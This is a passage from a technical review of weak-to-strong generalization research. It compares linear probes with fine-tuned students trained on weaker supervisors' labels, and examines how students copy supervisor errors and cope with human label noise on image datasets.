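These image experiments are an incomplete analogy for weak labels, because all their labels were correct and a network that recognised the bird could fit every one. Training on a weak supervisor's mistakes rewards the student for wrong answers. The 78% result is therefore better evidence about weak supervision than the image results, although Burns and colleagues describe it in much less detail.

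Retraining the last layer also doesn't always stop a model from relying on the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could raise accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. The method is also harder to use with weak supervision because it needs trustworthy labels on examples where the cue and the right answer disagree, which a weak supervisor is likely to mislabel.

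### Probes trained by probes

In the separate study by Burns and colleagues, supervisors and students were all probes. Each probe trained for up to 200 passes over the data, with early stopping on weak labels and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

Linear probing showed a similar general pattern to fine-tuning, but with lower accuracy. The supervisors and ceilings were probes too, so the trends can be similar even when accuracy differs greatly. The similarity makes probing useful for testing new ideas with little compute, which is how Burns and colleagues used it.

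Some ideas carried over from probes to fine-tuned models better than others. One that did was an auxiliary confidence loss, which replaces the weak label in the training loss by

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

The student can then reduce its loss by being confident in its own answer, even where the supervisor disagrees. This loss gave positive early results with probes. With fine-tuning, it raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it was slightly harmful for smaller students.

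Two simpler penalties on uncertain predictions helped probes in preliminary trials, but in fine-tuning they generally did worse than the main confidence loss. Bootstrapping, which trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before, also looked promising with probes. It clearly helped fine-tuned students on chess, but in preliminary trials it produced only small gains on text and none on preferences. A method's success with probes therefore only weakly predicts how much it will help a fine-tuned student.

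### Limiting the change without freezing the features

If copying errors were mainly a result of changing the weights too freely, a mild restriction might keep most of fine-tuning's accuracy and some of the probe's protection. Burns and colleagues tried several such restrictions on weak labels. None improved on ordinary fine-tuning:

- LP-FT
- LoRA, even when they varied the rank of the update
- stronger weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training)
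- averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

These trials were preliminary. Burns and colleagues say they did not tune each method optimally and that more thorough work might get much better results. The failure of LP-FT is therefore only weak evidence against it, and they report no accuracies that would show how close it came to succeeding.

They also suggest why restrictions might have had little imitation to prevent. Their larger students were not very good at imitating the weak labels, and agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. A penalty against imitation could matter more for a student that can easily predict its supervisor. This limits the whole comparison between probes and fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning copies few of the errors it could copy, freezing the features can prevent fewer errors but still lowers ceiling accuracy by ten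 points.

Prompting changes no weights and does not restrict the answer to a linear function of the features. For seven text tasks, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples into the prompt and asked the strong model to label new inputs. Small models did poorly, but the largest matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. So a large model can, when prompted, use knowledge that a probe on its final activations may miss. The comparison may overstate how well prompting works, since the pretraining data probably included similar questions.

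### Image experiments with frozen features

The clearest success for a probe trained on weak labels comes from image classification. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. They tested the students on another 10,000 photographs.

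| Strong model | Supervisor | Probe on weak labels | Probe on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both probes beat the supervisor by a clear margin. DINO's pretraining used no category labels, so the students cannot have already learned the classification task from labelled examples, whereas a language model may have learned to answer science questions that way.

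The ViT-B/8 probe was more accurate but had the lower PGR. Its better features added 11.2 points to the ceiling but only 3.5 to the accuracy reached with weak labels, so the accuracy lost by training on weak labels rose from 3.0 points to 10.7. A low-capacity classifier can therefore still lose a lot of accuracy to a weak supervisor if its features are good enough to give it a high ceiling. The experiment had no fine-tuned student, so it does not show whether freezing the features helped.

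Probes on image models do not always perform so well. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) trained CLIP-based students on labels from a weaker pretrained model. Linear probes often overfitted to the weak model and ended up with test accuracy close to the weak model's. Prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few input vectors, often did the same.

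The difference may arise because AlexNet and DINO learned in very different ways, so DINO's features may not express AlexNet's mistakes well. Weaker and stronger models with similar pretraining may share more features. The theory of frozen features predicts more copying when the features overlap more, but neither experiment measured this overlap.

### The open replication

EleutherAI came closer to a matched comparison on language models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained the probes and the student on the same supervisor's labels, but it fine-tuned the student with rank-8 LoRA adapters instead of updating all its weights, and usually added a confidence loss.

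Of 25 datasets, four were uninformative because every model was almost perfect on them. The LoRA student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. EleutherAI then fitted two kinds of probe, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, to the activations at layer 16, halfway through the student. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input using the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. It is not linear, but like a linear probe, it does not change the student's features.

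EleutherAI used the probes in three ways. In the simplest, the probe itself was the student. It did poorly on many datasets but occasionally beat the LoRA student on others. Some probes had such low PGRs that EleutherAI cut them off the graph.

The filtering experiments used the probe to find bad labels. EleutherAI usually removed the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the supervisor, and trained the student on the rest. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and every removed label is one of them, the error rate among the remaining labels falls to 11%. If the removed labels are wrong only as often as average, the rate stays at 20% and the student has less data. Filtering did not consistently help, so the probe's disagreements were probably not a reliable sign of supervisor error. Alternatively, filtering may have removed wrong labels but also too many difficult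 examples.

In the relabelling experiments, the student trained on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's. The probe was meant to rely on the strong model's prominent features and so reproduce fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Training on its predictions also did worse than ordinary training on weak labels.

Poor settings do not seem to explain these failures. EleutherAI varied the layer, the number of neighbours and the strength of the penalty on the logistic probe's weights, and found no combination that was obviously better. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. On most datasets, results got steadily worse as the number of neighbours rose above 50. Where logistic regression worked at all, it did best with a penalty of about 0.01. A stronger penalty should favour the most prominent patterns in the features, so it should have helped more often if the right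 answers were more prominent than the supervisor's errors.

These probes did not provide a useful way to separate the student's knowledge from the supervisor's mistakes. This narrower conclusion fits the results better than EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the many students that remained below their ceilings, unless the ceiling models learned something new from correct labels.

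### Differences that could favour one method

None of these experiments changes only the choice between freezing and fine-tuning. The main training settings were as follows.

| Student | Source of the weak labels | What trains | Passes over the data | Regularisation and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned small model | All weights | Up to 2 | Early stopping on weak labels |
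| GPT-4 family, probe-only study | Probe on a small model | Classifier on the final activations | Up to 200 | No weight decay; early stopping on weak labels |
| Llama 3 8B, adapted | Small model trained with LoRA | LoRA adapters | Up to 3 | Usually a confidence loss; early stopping on weak labels |
| Llama 3 8B, logistic probe | Small model trained with LoRA | Classifier on layer 16 of 32 | Not stated | Penalty of 0.01 on squared weights |

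Several of these differences could change the result:

- **Layer.** The final activations may be a poor place to read an answer, because they are specialised for predicting the next word. The 72% ceiling could therefore underestimate what a probe on a middle layer would reach. EleutherAI's sweep suggests that the difference is small, at least for Llama 3 8B.
- **Training time.** A probe that makes 200 passes has more opportunities to absorb weaker patterns in the labels than one that stops after two. The numbers are not directly comparable with those for fine-tuning, however, since a small classifier on fixed features can need many more steps to fit the same data.
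- **Regularisation.** The GPT-4 probes had no weight penalty and the Llama 3 probes had one. The Llama 3 student usually had a confidence loss that its probes lacked, although that loss had at most a small effect at this scale.
- **Supervisor.** A probe on a small model probably makes more mistakes than a fine-tuned small model, and different ones. Its mistakes are linear in the small model's features, which might make them easier for a probe on a related large model to copy.
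- **Starting point.** Burns and colleagues started their fine-tuned classifiers from the language model's own output weights, but gave the probes new heads. Fine-tuned students may have begun with some ability to do the task.
- **Model selection.** Early stopping on weak labels favours the version that best predicts the supervisor, which is not always the most accurate one. The students of Burns and colleagues did overfit to weak labels, so the stopping rule could affect the two methods differently. They also checked methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held out their largest model and about half of the text datasets. EleutherAI compared probe settings by their performance on correct labels, an advantage that a real trainer would not have, and still found none that worked consistently.

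These differences make the size of the probe's disadvantage uncertain. They are less likely to turn it into an advantage on text classification, because the ten-point difference in ceilings does not depend on the supervisor and the middle-layer probes also failed on many datasets.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, no study appears to have trained both a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned student on the same weak labels using a newer language model. Most recent work trains only one kind of student. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned students such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a confidence loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also fine-tuned its students, which were Qwen-14B models. On the three tasks in one of its comparisons, supervisors scored between 78.9% and 83.8% and fine-tuned ceilings between 89.7% and 93.4%, leaving a gap of about ten points for a better method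 to recover. It is unknown whether probes on the same model could have reached those ceilings.

Xue and colleagues used frozen features to predict the results of fine-tuning, which is different from training a probe and comparing its accuracy with that of a fine-tuned model. Yao and colleagues may have used probes as students, but their paper describes the training inconsistently. They trained the students for one pass on weak labels and reported a peak accuracy that they call competitive with or better than earlier results. Those results came from other models and sometimes other data, so they don't show how accurate a student fine-tuned on the same labels would be.

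The ten-point gap may therefore be out of date. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, probes trained on correct labels became more accurate during early pretraining, which suggests that more capable models could represent more tasks linearly. But more capable models may also gain more from fine-tuning, so better features would not necessarily narrow the gap.

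## Experiments on which supervisor errors students copy

Fine-tuning has scored higher than linear probing in comparisons on language tasks, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a fine-tuned student repeats more of its supervisor's mistakes than a probe does. That requires comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's question by question. Burns and colleagues did this for fine-tuned students in 2023, and separately for probes that could reproduce their supervisor exactly.

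### Agreement between fine-tuned students and their supervisors

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students trained with ordinary fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more test inputs than the supervisors got right. This happened on text classification, chess and chat preferences, and at every model size. Agreement that high must include shared mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 65% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, both can be right on at most 65%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

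On yes-or-no tasks, overall agreement and the two accuracies are enough to calculate the exact share of mistakes that the student repeats. If A is overall agreement, w the supervisor's accuracy and s the student's, then

agreement on errors = (1 + A − w − s) / (2(1 − w))

This follows because A is the share of questions both get right plus the share both get wrong, while w + s − 1 is the share both get right minus the share both get wrong. If w is 65% and A is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time repeats 64% of the supervisor's mistakes, and one that is right 78% of the time repeats 53%. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) takes its baseline students' agreement of 0.87 to 0.90 as a sign that they may be copying errors, but the same figures could come mostly from shared correct answers.

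Burns and colleagues also measured agreement on only the questions that the supervisor got wrong. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them and trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. Part of the trend may occur simply because larger students make fewer mistakes of any kind and so share fewer by coincidence.

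Goel and colleagues compared their students with strong models trained on correct labels, which helps separate the two explanations. The students repeated about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes on questions that the model trained on correct labels got right. Where the supervisor was right and that model was wrong, they gave the supervisor's answer 42% of the time. So the students did learn from their supervisors, but when the two models disagreed, they more often gave the answer of the model trained on correct labels.

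Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors with dissimilar mistakes, but the accuracy gap between student and supervisor partly explains this. The correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 when they controlled for that gap.

### Copying increases during training

On chat preferences, students slightly larger than their supervisors usually became more accurate throughout training. When students were much larger, their accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before they had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain the fall. The students were probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions. Oh and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their artificial task with plentiful labels.

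Burns and colleagues estimated how much PGR students lose by training too long on weak labels by stopping training when accuracy on the true labels was highest. On text classification, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training and about 10 points higher than with early stopping on weak labels, so early stopping on weak labels avoided only about a third of the loss. This makes sense because held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a student learning those errors still appears to improve. On chat preferences, stopping by the true labels raised PGR by about 5 points.

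A real trainer could not stop this way, and the estimates may be slightly too high because each is the best of many noisy accuracy measurements. The confidence loss, which reduces copying without freezing any weights, also reduced this kind of overfitting.

Later studies trained for longer or on more labels. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023) models to recognise the more harmless of two replies, giving each student about 4,000 weakly labelled examples. With more passes over the data, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. An exact copy of the supervisor would have matched that score, so the student had probably also memorised individual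 labels. Copying also made the students' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, because the small supervisors were better calibrated.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) studies training one language model to match another's predictions on much more data, between 8 and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). Students larger than their supervisor beat it only when data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. This fits the prediction for unlimited labels and the upper limit on useful labels in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

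### A probe that can reproduce its supervisor

To test what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues built a supervisor from the student's own features:

1. They ran the SciQ questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved its activations, a list of d numbers for each question.
2. They trained the supervisor, a linear probe, on only the first k of these numbers, using 10,000 correctly labelled examples.
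3. The supervisor labelled the other 13,000 examples as 0 or 1.
4. They trained the student, a probe on all d numbers, on those labels.

The student can copy the supervisor exactly by using the same weights on the first k numbers and zero on the rest. It can also do better in principle, because the remaining numbers contain information the supervisor lacked.

The student barely improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on test questions much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

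Freezing the features did not prevent copying here, because they could already express every supervisor mistake. Li and Cai's theory and Xue and colleagues' criterion both predict this. Wu and colleagues find that a linear student inherits errors one-to-one in the directions it has learned. This set-up is close to the worst case for a probe, since the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's. A separate small model shares only some of its features with a large one, so a probe on the large model should copy less.

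Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. If 30% of labels are flipped, questions whose answer is yes are still labeled "yes" 70% of the time. No feature predicts which labels are wrong, so the errors average out with enough examples.

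The mixed case used labels from the supervisor with k = 300, with random flips added. The student recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, averaging out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

A student can reach a PGR of 50% without correcting any of the original supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original supervisor is right 70% of the time and a random 20% of its labels are then flipped, which leaves 62% of them correct. A student that averages out the flips returns to 70%. If the ceiling is 78%, the student's PGR relative to the flipped labels is 50%, but it still makes all of the original supervisor's mistakes.

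### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different mistakes. For each dataset they started from the correct labels and flipped just enough to match a weak model's accuracy. They flipped one of the following:

- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts, or those with the shortest
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
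- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then began to learns its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

The experiment did not compare these students with probes, and a probe may be unable to learn a rule that a fine-tuned student learns quickly. Suppose a model has two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1, for whether an answer is right and whether it is long. Half of the answers are right. Three hypothetical supervisors each label 75% of answers correctly, and the students have unlimited labels.

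| Supervisor's mistakes | Probe: accuracy | Probe: agreement on errors | Student able to fit everything: accuracy | Student able to fit everything: agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a random 25% of labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverses the label of every long answer (25% are long) | 100% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Accepts every long answer (50% are long) | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

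A student has to multiply the correctness and length features to reproduce the second supervisor's labels. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the features, so the best probe ignores length and gets every question right. The third supervisor accepts an answer if it is right or long. A probe can reproduce this rule by adding the two features, so it copies every mistake. Freezing the features therefore helps only with the second supervisor, and it would not help there if pretraining had already produced a feature for the product.

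Freezing the student's features therefore blocks only the supervisor errors that those features do not already encode. Li and Cai give an example with squared error in which two groups of supervisors have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 with the group whose largest part of the error lies outside the student's features, and 6 with the other group.

A trainer usually cannot tell from unlabelled data which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations that have the same inputs, supervisors and students and differ only in the unknown correct answers. A given student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

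Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor's errors trivially easy to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated whether the weak model considered the answer correct. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A probe would probably have done no better, since the model's activations almost certainly encode a label stated in the prompt.

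### Reducing copying without freezing the features

Several newer methods still let the features change, but they alter the labels or the training objective. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers were consistent. With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion weights, accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. This raised PGR from 7% to 99% because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than six points. With DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.1%.

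Stricter filtering eventually made results worse because it removed the harder questions. On the MATH dataset, it lowered average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the trained student answer the discarded questions and adding its consistent answers to the training data. However, filtering for consistency doesn't reliably catch systematic errors, because it keeps a mistake that the weak model makes all ten times.

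The most direct recent measurement of copying comes from speech recognition. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, trained a student on recorded phone calls that a Whisper speech model had transcribed. With supervised fine-tuning, the student reproduced nearly 100% of Whisper's wrong words. With reinforcement learning on the same transcripts, it reproduced 68% when a transcript had one error and 27% when it had eleven or more.

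In the reinforcement learning method, the student produces four transcripts of a recording, and training favours those closest to Whisper's. If none of the four contains Whisper's wrong word, the mismatch lowers all four scores equally, so it doesn't affect which ones training favours. The student therefore learns mainly the errors it already tends to make. Before training, Whisper's wrong words appeared in only 10% to 30% of the student's transcripts.

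With labels from the smallest Whisper model, the student got 14.1% of words wrong after reinforcement learning and 32.1% after supervised fine-tuning. With correct transcripts, supervised fine-tuning was slightly better, so reinforcement learning did better on the Whisper labels because it was less affected by wrong labels. The results may not apply to weak supervision, because Whisper was initially far better than the student at transcribing these calls. The copying rates also seem to come from recordings used in training, so they partly reflect memorisation.

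In this experiment, the student trained with supervised fine-tuning copied almost all of the supervisor's errors, even though the speech encoder was frozen and the language model was changed only through LoRA. Limiting which weights can change evidently doesn't prevent copying when the trainable weights can still fit the errors.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, AI agents found a method that uses a probe to choose the training data. It favours examples whose weak label a probe can predict from the strong model's frozen features, combines this with three other measures, and fine-tunes the student on the best half. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences, far above the best method tuned by hand. If the features had encoded most of the supervisor's errors, this selection should have kept those errors in the training data. The method's success suggests that the features did not encode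 most of them, at least for this pair of models. The evidence is weak, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring against the true labels, and the other three measures may account for much of the gain.

### No direct comparison of copying

As of December 2026, no study appears to report agreement with the supervisor's errors for both a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned student trained on the same weak labels. Burns and colleagues measured this for fine-tuned students, but for probes they reported only overall agreement, in the SciQ experiment, where the supervisor was itself a probe on the student's features. Goel and colleagues measured copying only in fine-tuned students. *Explanation, Debate, Align* reports student–supervisor agreement and the accuracy of linear probes, but it used the probes to test how well the features represented certain concepts, not as students.

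The claim that a probe copies fewer of a real weak model's errors than a fully fine-tuned student does is therefore untested. Anyone who has trained both kinds of student on the same labels could test it using only the students' saved predictions and a test set with correct answers.

### Errors that people make

Freezing may help less when the supervisors are people. A language model's pretraining data contain a lot of text by people who are mistaken, and predicting that text well requires some representation of what they believe. Small models' mistakes are much rarer in those data. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future models to imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate weak models' errors, which would make the results of current experiments too optimistic.

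Suppose a model has one feature for whether a statement is true and another for whether most people would call it true. If people label the data, the second feature fits their labels better wherever a misconception is common. A probe can put all its weight on that feature and reproduce the misconception without any change to the model.

However, a model that can predict human errors does not necessarily represent them linearly. It might predict what a person would say only when prompted to, or by combining features in a way that a linear probe cannot. Some human mistakes come from haste or fatigue, and these may behave more like random label flips, which either kind of student can average out. To check whether their results carry over to human supervisors, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children label data for the strongest models.

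## Evidence from human labelling errors on image data

On small photographs, full fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing when all the labels are correct, but usually less accurate when people have mislabelled about 40% of the images. The evidence comes from CIFAR-N, a set of human labels for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories). Both collections also have correct labels, so researchers can train models on labels that contain human mistakes and measure accuracy against the correct ones.

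### Probing and LP-FT on human labels

Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. According to the rates published with the dataset, a single person's label was wrong for 17% to 18% of images, and the majority vote was wrong for 9%. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three people gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with LP-FT on these labels, using three pretrained networks: a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images without their labels, and a small DINOv2 model trained on a much larger unlabelled collection. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

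| Pretrained network | Method | Correct labels | Majority vote (9% wrong) | One person's labels (17% wrong) | "Worst" (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Probe | 90.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | LP-FT | 95.9% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled CIFAR | Probe | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled CIFAR | LP-FT | 94.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 65.0% |
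| DINOv2 (small) | Probe | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 (small) | LP-FT | 98.2% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 67.4% |

With correct labels, LP-FT outperforms the linear probe on all three networks. With the ImageNet network, the two methods perform equally well when about 17% of the labels are wrong. With the other two networks, the probe already outperforms LP-FT at 9%. On the "Worst" set, the probes lose about 5 points compared with correct labels, while LP-FT loses between 24 and 31.

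On CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels are wrong, LP-FT keeps a narrow lead in one case.

| Pretrained network | Probe, correct labels | LP-FT, correct labels | Probe, human labels | LP-FT, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.8% | 82.3% | 62.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled CIFAR | 69.9% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 (small) | 83.8% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 64.8% |

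Freezing the features also lowers the ceiling most for the ImageNet network, where the probe's ceiling is 10.5 points below LP-FT's, compared with 4.5 and 6.2 points for the other two networks. Burns and colleagues found a ten-point gap on text tasks, so the ImageNet result may be the best guide to language models. However, the lead is only one point, and Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated runs of LP-FT.

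### How long fine-tuning runs

Zhu and colleagues do not state how long the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT lasted or whether they stopped it early. This could matter a great deal, because a large network that trains for long enough memorises individual wrong labels. The probes had some protection against this because Zhu and colleagues chose each probe's weight penalty and number of optimisation steps by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out human labels. They do not describe a similar search for LP-FT.

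In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) show how much the stopping point can matter when linear probes and fully fine-tuned networks are trained on CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors. Each cell below gives the best accuracy during training, then the final accuracy. In the last column, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image.

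| Pretrained network | Method | 60% random flips | 90% random flips | 40% image-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Probe | 81.0% / 74.7% | 64.6% / 39.5% | 61.7% / 57.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning | 88.6% / 77.4% | 63.4% / 49.6% | 64.8% / 62.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Probe | 70.3% / 64.5% | 52.5% / 33.4% | 62.0% / 53.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Full fine-tuning | 79.4% / 75.1% | 54.2% / 49.4% | 57.8% / 55.3% |
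| CLIP ViT-B | Probe | 74.0% / 69.8% | 51.2% / 35.1% | 63.4% / 59.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B | Full fine-tuning | 80.2% / 80.2% | 27.5% / 27.5% | 72.8% / 56.0% |

With 60% of labels flipped at random, full fine-tuning beats the probe on all three networks, even at the end of training. This is nearly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with 40% human errors. The two studies differ in the kind of error, the form of fine-tuning and probably the length of training, so the 20-point losses in the CIFAR-N experiments may be due as much to the training schedule as to fine-tuning itself.

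The probes also deteriorated. With 90% random flips, the ViT probe fell from 64.6% to 39.5%. Its features were frozen, so the classifier itself must have memorised wrong labels. A probe with 768 features and 100 categories has about 77,000 weights, more than the 50,000 training images. Preventing memorisation therefore requires a weight penalty or early stopping as well as frozen features. The risk is greatest when labels are scarce, a setting that *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies with only 5,000 images.

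A newer comparison favours the probe, but not only because of wrong labels. In *LiLAW* (2025), on CIFAR-100 with 50% added label errors, the probe reached 74.7% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 46.3%. Fine-tuning was already 6 points behind with no added errors, which suggests that its settings were poor for this dataset. With the added errors, its accuracy also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.8 points).

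### Relative signal strength

The number of wrong labels matters less than whether the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of input. Zhu and colleagues measure this with relative signal strength. For a yes-or-no task, let η(x) be the probability that the correct label for input x is yes, and η̃(x) the probability that the training label is yes. Then

relative signal strength at x = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }

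Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.9. If the training labels are yes with probability 0.6, the signal strength is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The labels still favour the correct answer, but by a smaller margin, so a student needs more of them. If the labels are yes with probability 0.4, the ratio is negative and the signal strength is 0. Training on more such labels only increases a student's confidence in the wrong answer.

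With more than two categories, the measure takes the top category's lead over each rival in the training labels and divides it by the corresponding lead in the correct labels. The smallest of these ratios is the signal strength.

Zhu and colleagues use this measure to limit what any training method can achieve. Take all problems with K categories in which at least a share 1 − ε of inputs have a signal strength above κ. Whatever the method, some problem in this group forces an expected error, beyond the lowest possible error, of at least

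((K − 1)/K) ε + c/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training labels and c is a constant. The second term shrinks with more data, but the first does not. In the proof, every training label in the no-signal region names the same category, while the true category could be any of the K. No method can then do better than guess, and a guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K.

Training as if every label were correct comes close to this limit. Its extra error is at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data, provided the student can represent the best predictor of the training labels. So without further assumptions, no method can do much better in the worst case.

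### When wrong labels do no lasting harm

If every input has signal, ε is zero and a student with enough data can reach the lowest possible error. Zhu and colleagues call such a problem immune to label noise. When each input has one correct category, immunity requires only that the correct label be more likely than any particular wrong one. With ten categories, this can hold even if almost 90% of labels are wrong, as long as the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. With two categories, the limit is 50%.

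The condition is stricter if the input leaves some doubt about the category. Errors must then fall equally on all the wrong categories to guarantee immunity whatever the true probabilities are, because a bias towards one of them could make it appear more likely than the true most probable category when the two are close.

Experiments with random label flips on CIFAR-10 show the predicted sharp drop. A probe on full-size DINOv2 features scored 99.3% with correct labels, 99.1% with half of them flipped and 95.5% with 80% flipped, but 10.1% with 90% flipped. Tolerating heavy label noise does not require frozen features, since a small network that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on handwritten digits reached 91.3% with 80% of labels flipped.

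Human errors and artificial errors that depend on the image lower accuracy more than random flips do at the same error rate. With 40% of labels wrong, the same DINOv2 probe scored 99.1% with random flips, 95.7% with the "Worst" human labels and 93.4% with image-dependent errors. With 50% wrong, it scored 99.1% with random flips and 74.7% with image-dependent errors.

### Why contrastive features resist random errors

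In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) explain how a probe on good features averages out random label flips. They study contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image (such as crops or recoloured copies) and different features to different images.

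Suppose each category consists of subclasses, such as apples and oranges within fruit. If altered images within a subclass resemble one another and differ from those of other subclasses, contrastive learning produces features with one prominent direction for each subclass and little variation in other directions. The prominent directions align with the correct labels.

A probe with a weight penalty mainly uses the prominent directions. With M subclasses, n training labels, Gaussian label noise of variance σ² and a penalty of strength β, its mean squared error on the correct training labels is at most about

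(β/(1 + β))² + σ²(M/n)/(1 + β)²

when the subclasses are clearly separated. The first term is the cost of the penalty, and the second is the noise that the probe absorbs. With 50,000 images and ten subclasses, M/n is 0.0002, so almost all the noise averages out. To memorise a single wrong label, the probe would have to use one of the weak directions, and the penalty makes this expensive.

For random flips, Xue and colleagues prove that the probe recovers every correct training label if the share of wrong labels is below roughly

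1 / (1 + r·c)

where r is the size of the largest subclass divided by that of the smallest, and c is the largest share of any subclass's errors that goes to a single wrong category. With ten categories, equal subclasses and evenly spread errors, c is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the errors in a subclass go to one wrong category, c is 1 and the limit is 50%.

Label errors have to be spread over the subclasses for the probe to avoid learning them. Suppose a weak model labels most penguins as fish but makes no other mistakes. Very few labels in the dataset are wrong, but the penguin direction predicts "fish", so the probe learns to classify penguins as fish.

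Contrastive features help full fine-tuning too, at least at first. Pretraining makes small weight changes less able to fit individual labels, so the network takes longer to memorise them. After contrastive pretraining, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-32 scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels flipped. Adding a penalty that keeps predictions close to the network's earlier ones raised this to 77.7%.

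### Labels from a model

A weak model usually gives the same answer each time it sees an input, so each of its mistakes is a point with no signal, whether it outputs a firm label or a probability on the wrong side of one half. If it is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions, ε is 35%. The guarantee for ordinary training then allows an error of 35%, the same as the supervisor's.

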